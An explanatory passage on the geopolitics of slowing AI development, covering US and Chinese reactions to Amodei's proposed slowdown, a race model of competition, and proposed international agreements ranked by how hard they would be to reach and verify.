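Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September call within days. Trump rejected it, saying the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Kumari worries that other countries will have little say if the United States and China set the pace.

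The reaction from China was also hostile. Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants Chinese cooperation on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips.

The New Indian Express explains why competition is a problem using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the article, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting its supply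 of chips does not make it stop. Agreement becomes harder as each side becomes more convinced that only winning matters.

In a note to his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House moves in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't slow either country's AI development, but if the model is right, evidence of real accidents might do more to change a rival's behaviour than tighter chip controls would.

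### Proposed international agreements

Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty, according to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and a broad slowdown or pause would be the hardest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty for a halt would go at least that far.

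A ban on weapons work is easiest partly because neither country gains much when terrorists get help with weapons. A speed limit is harder because it restricts something both countries want. Amodei compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles, but The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks from the outside like one answering users' questions. In 1963 governments banned the nuclear tests they could detect, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which they could not detect. A speed limit would depend on verification tools that are still in development.

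China also has to want the deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling China to encourage a mutual deal. Such threats might persuade China to negotiate, but they could also convince it that the deal's real purpose is to hold it back.

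China might find a conditional limit easier to accept than a uniform slowdown, and the United States might find it harder. If both countries had to slow by the same proportion, the United States would stay ahead for as long as the agreement lasted. A conditional limit would let either country move faster once it showed that its systems were safe, so China could still hope to catch up. Both would have to trust the same tests of their most secret models, and American companies have only just begun to show theirs to outside evaluators at home.
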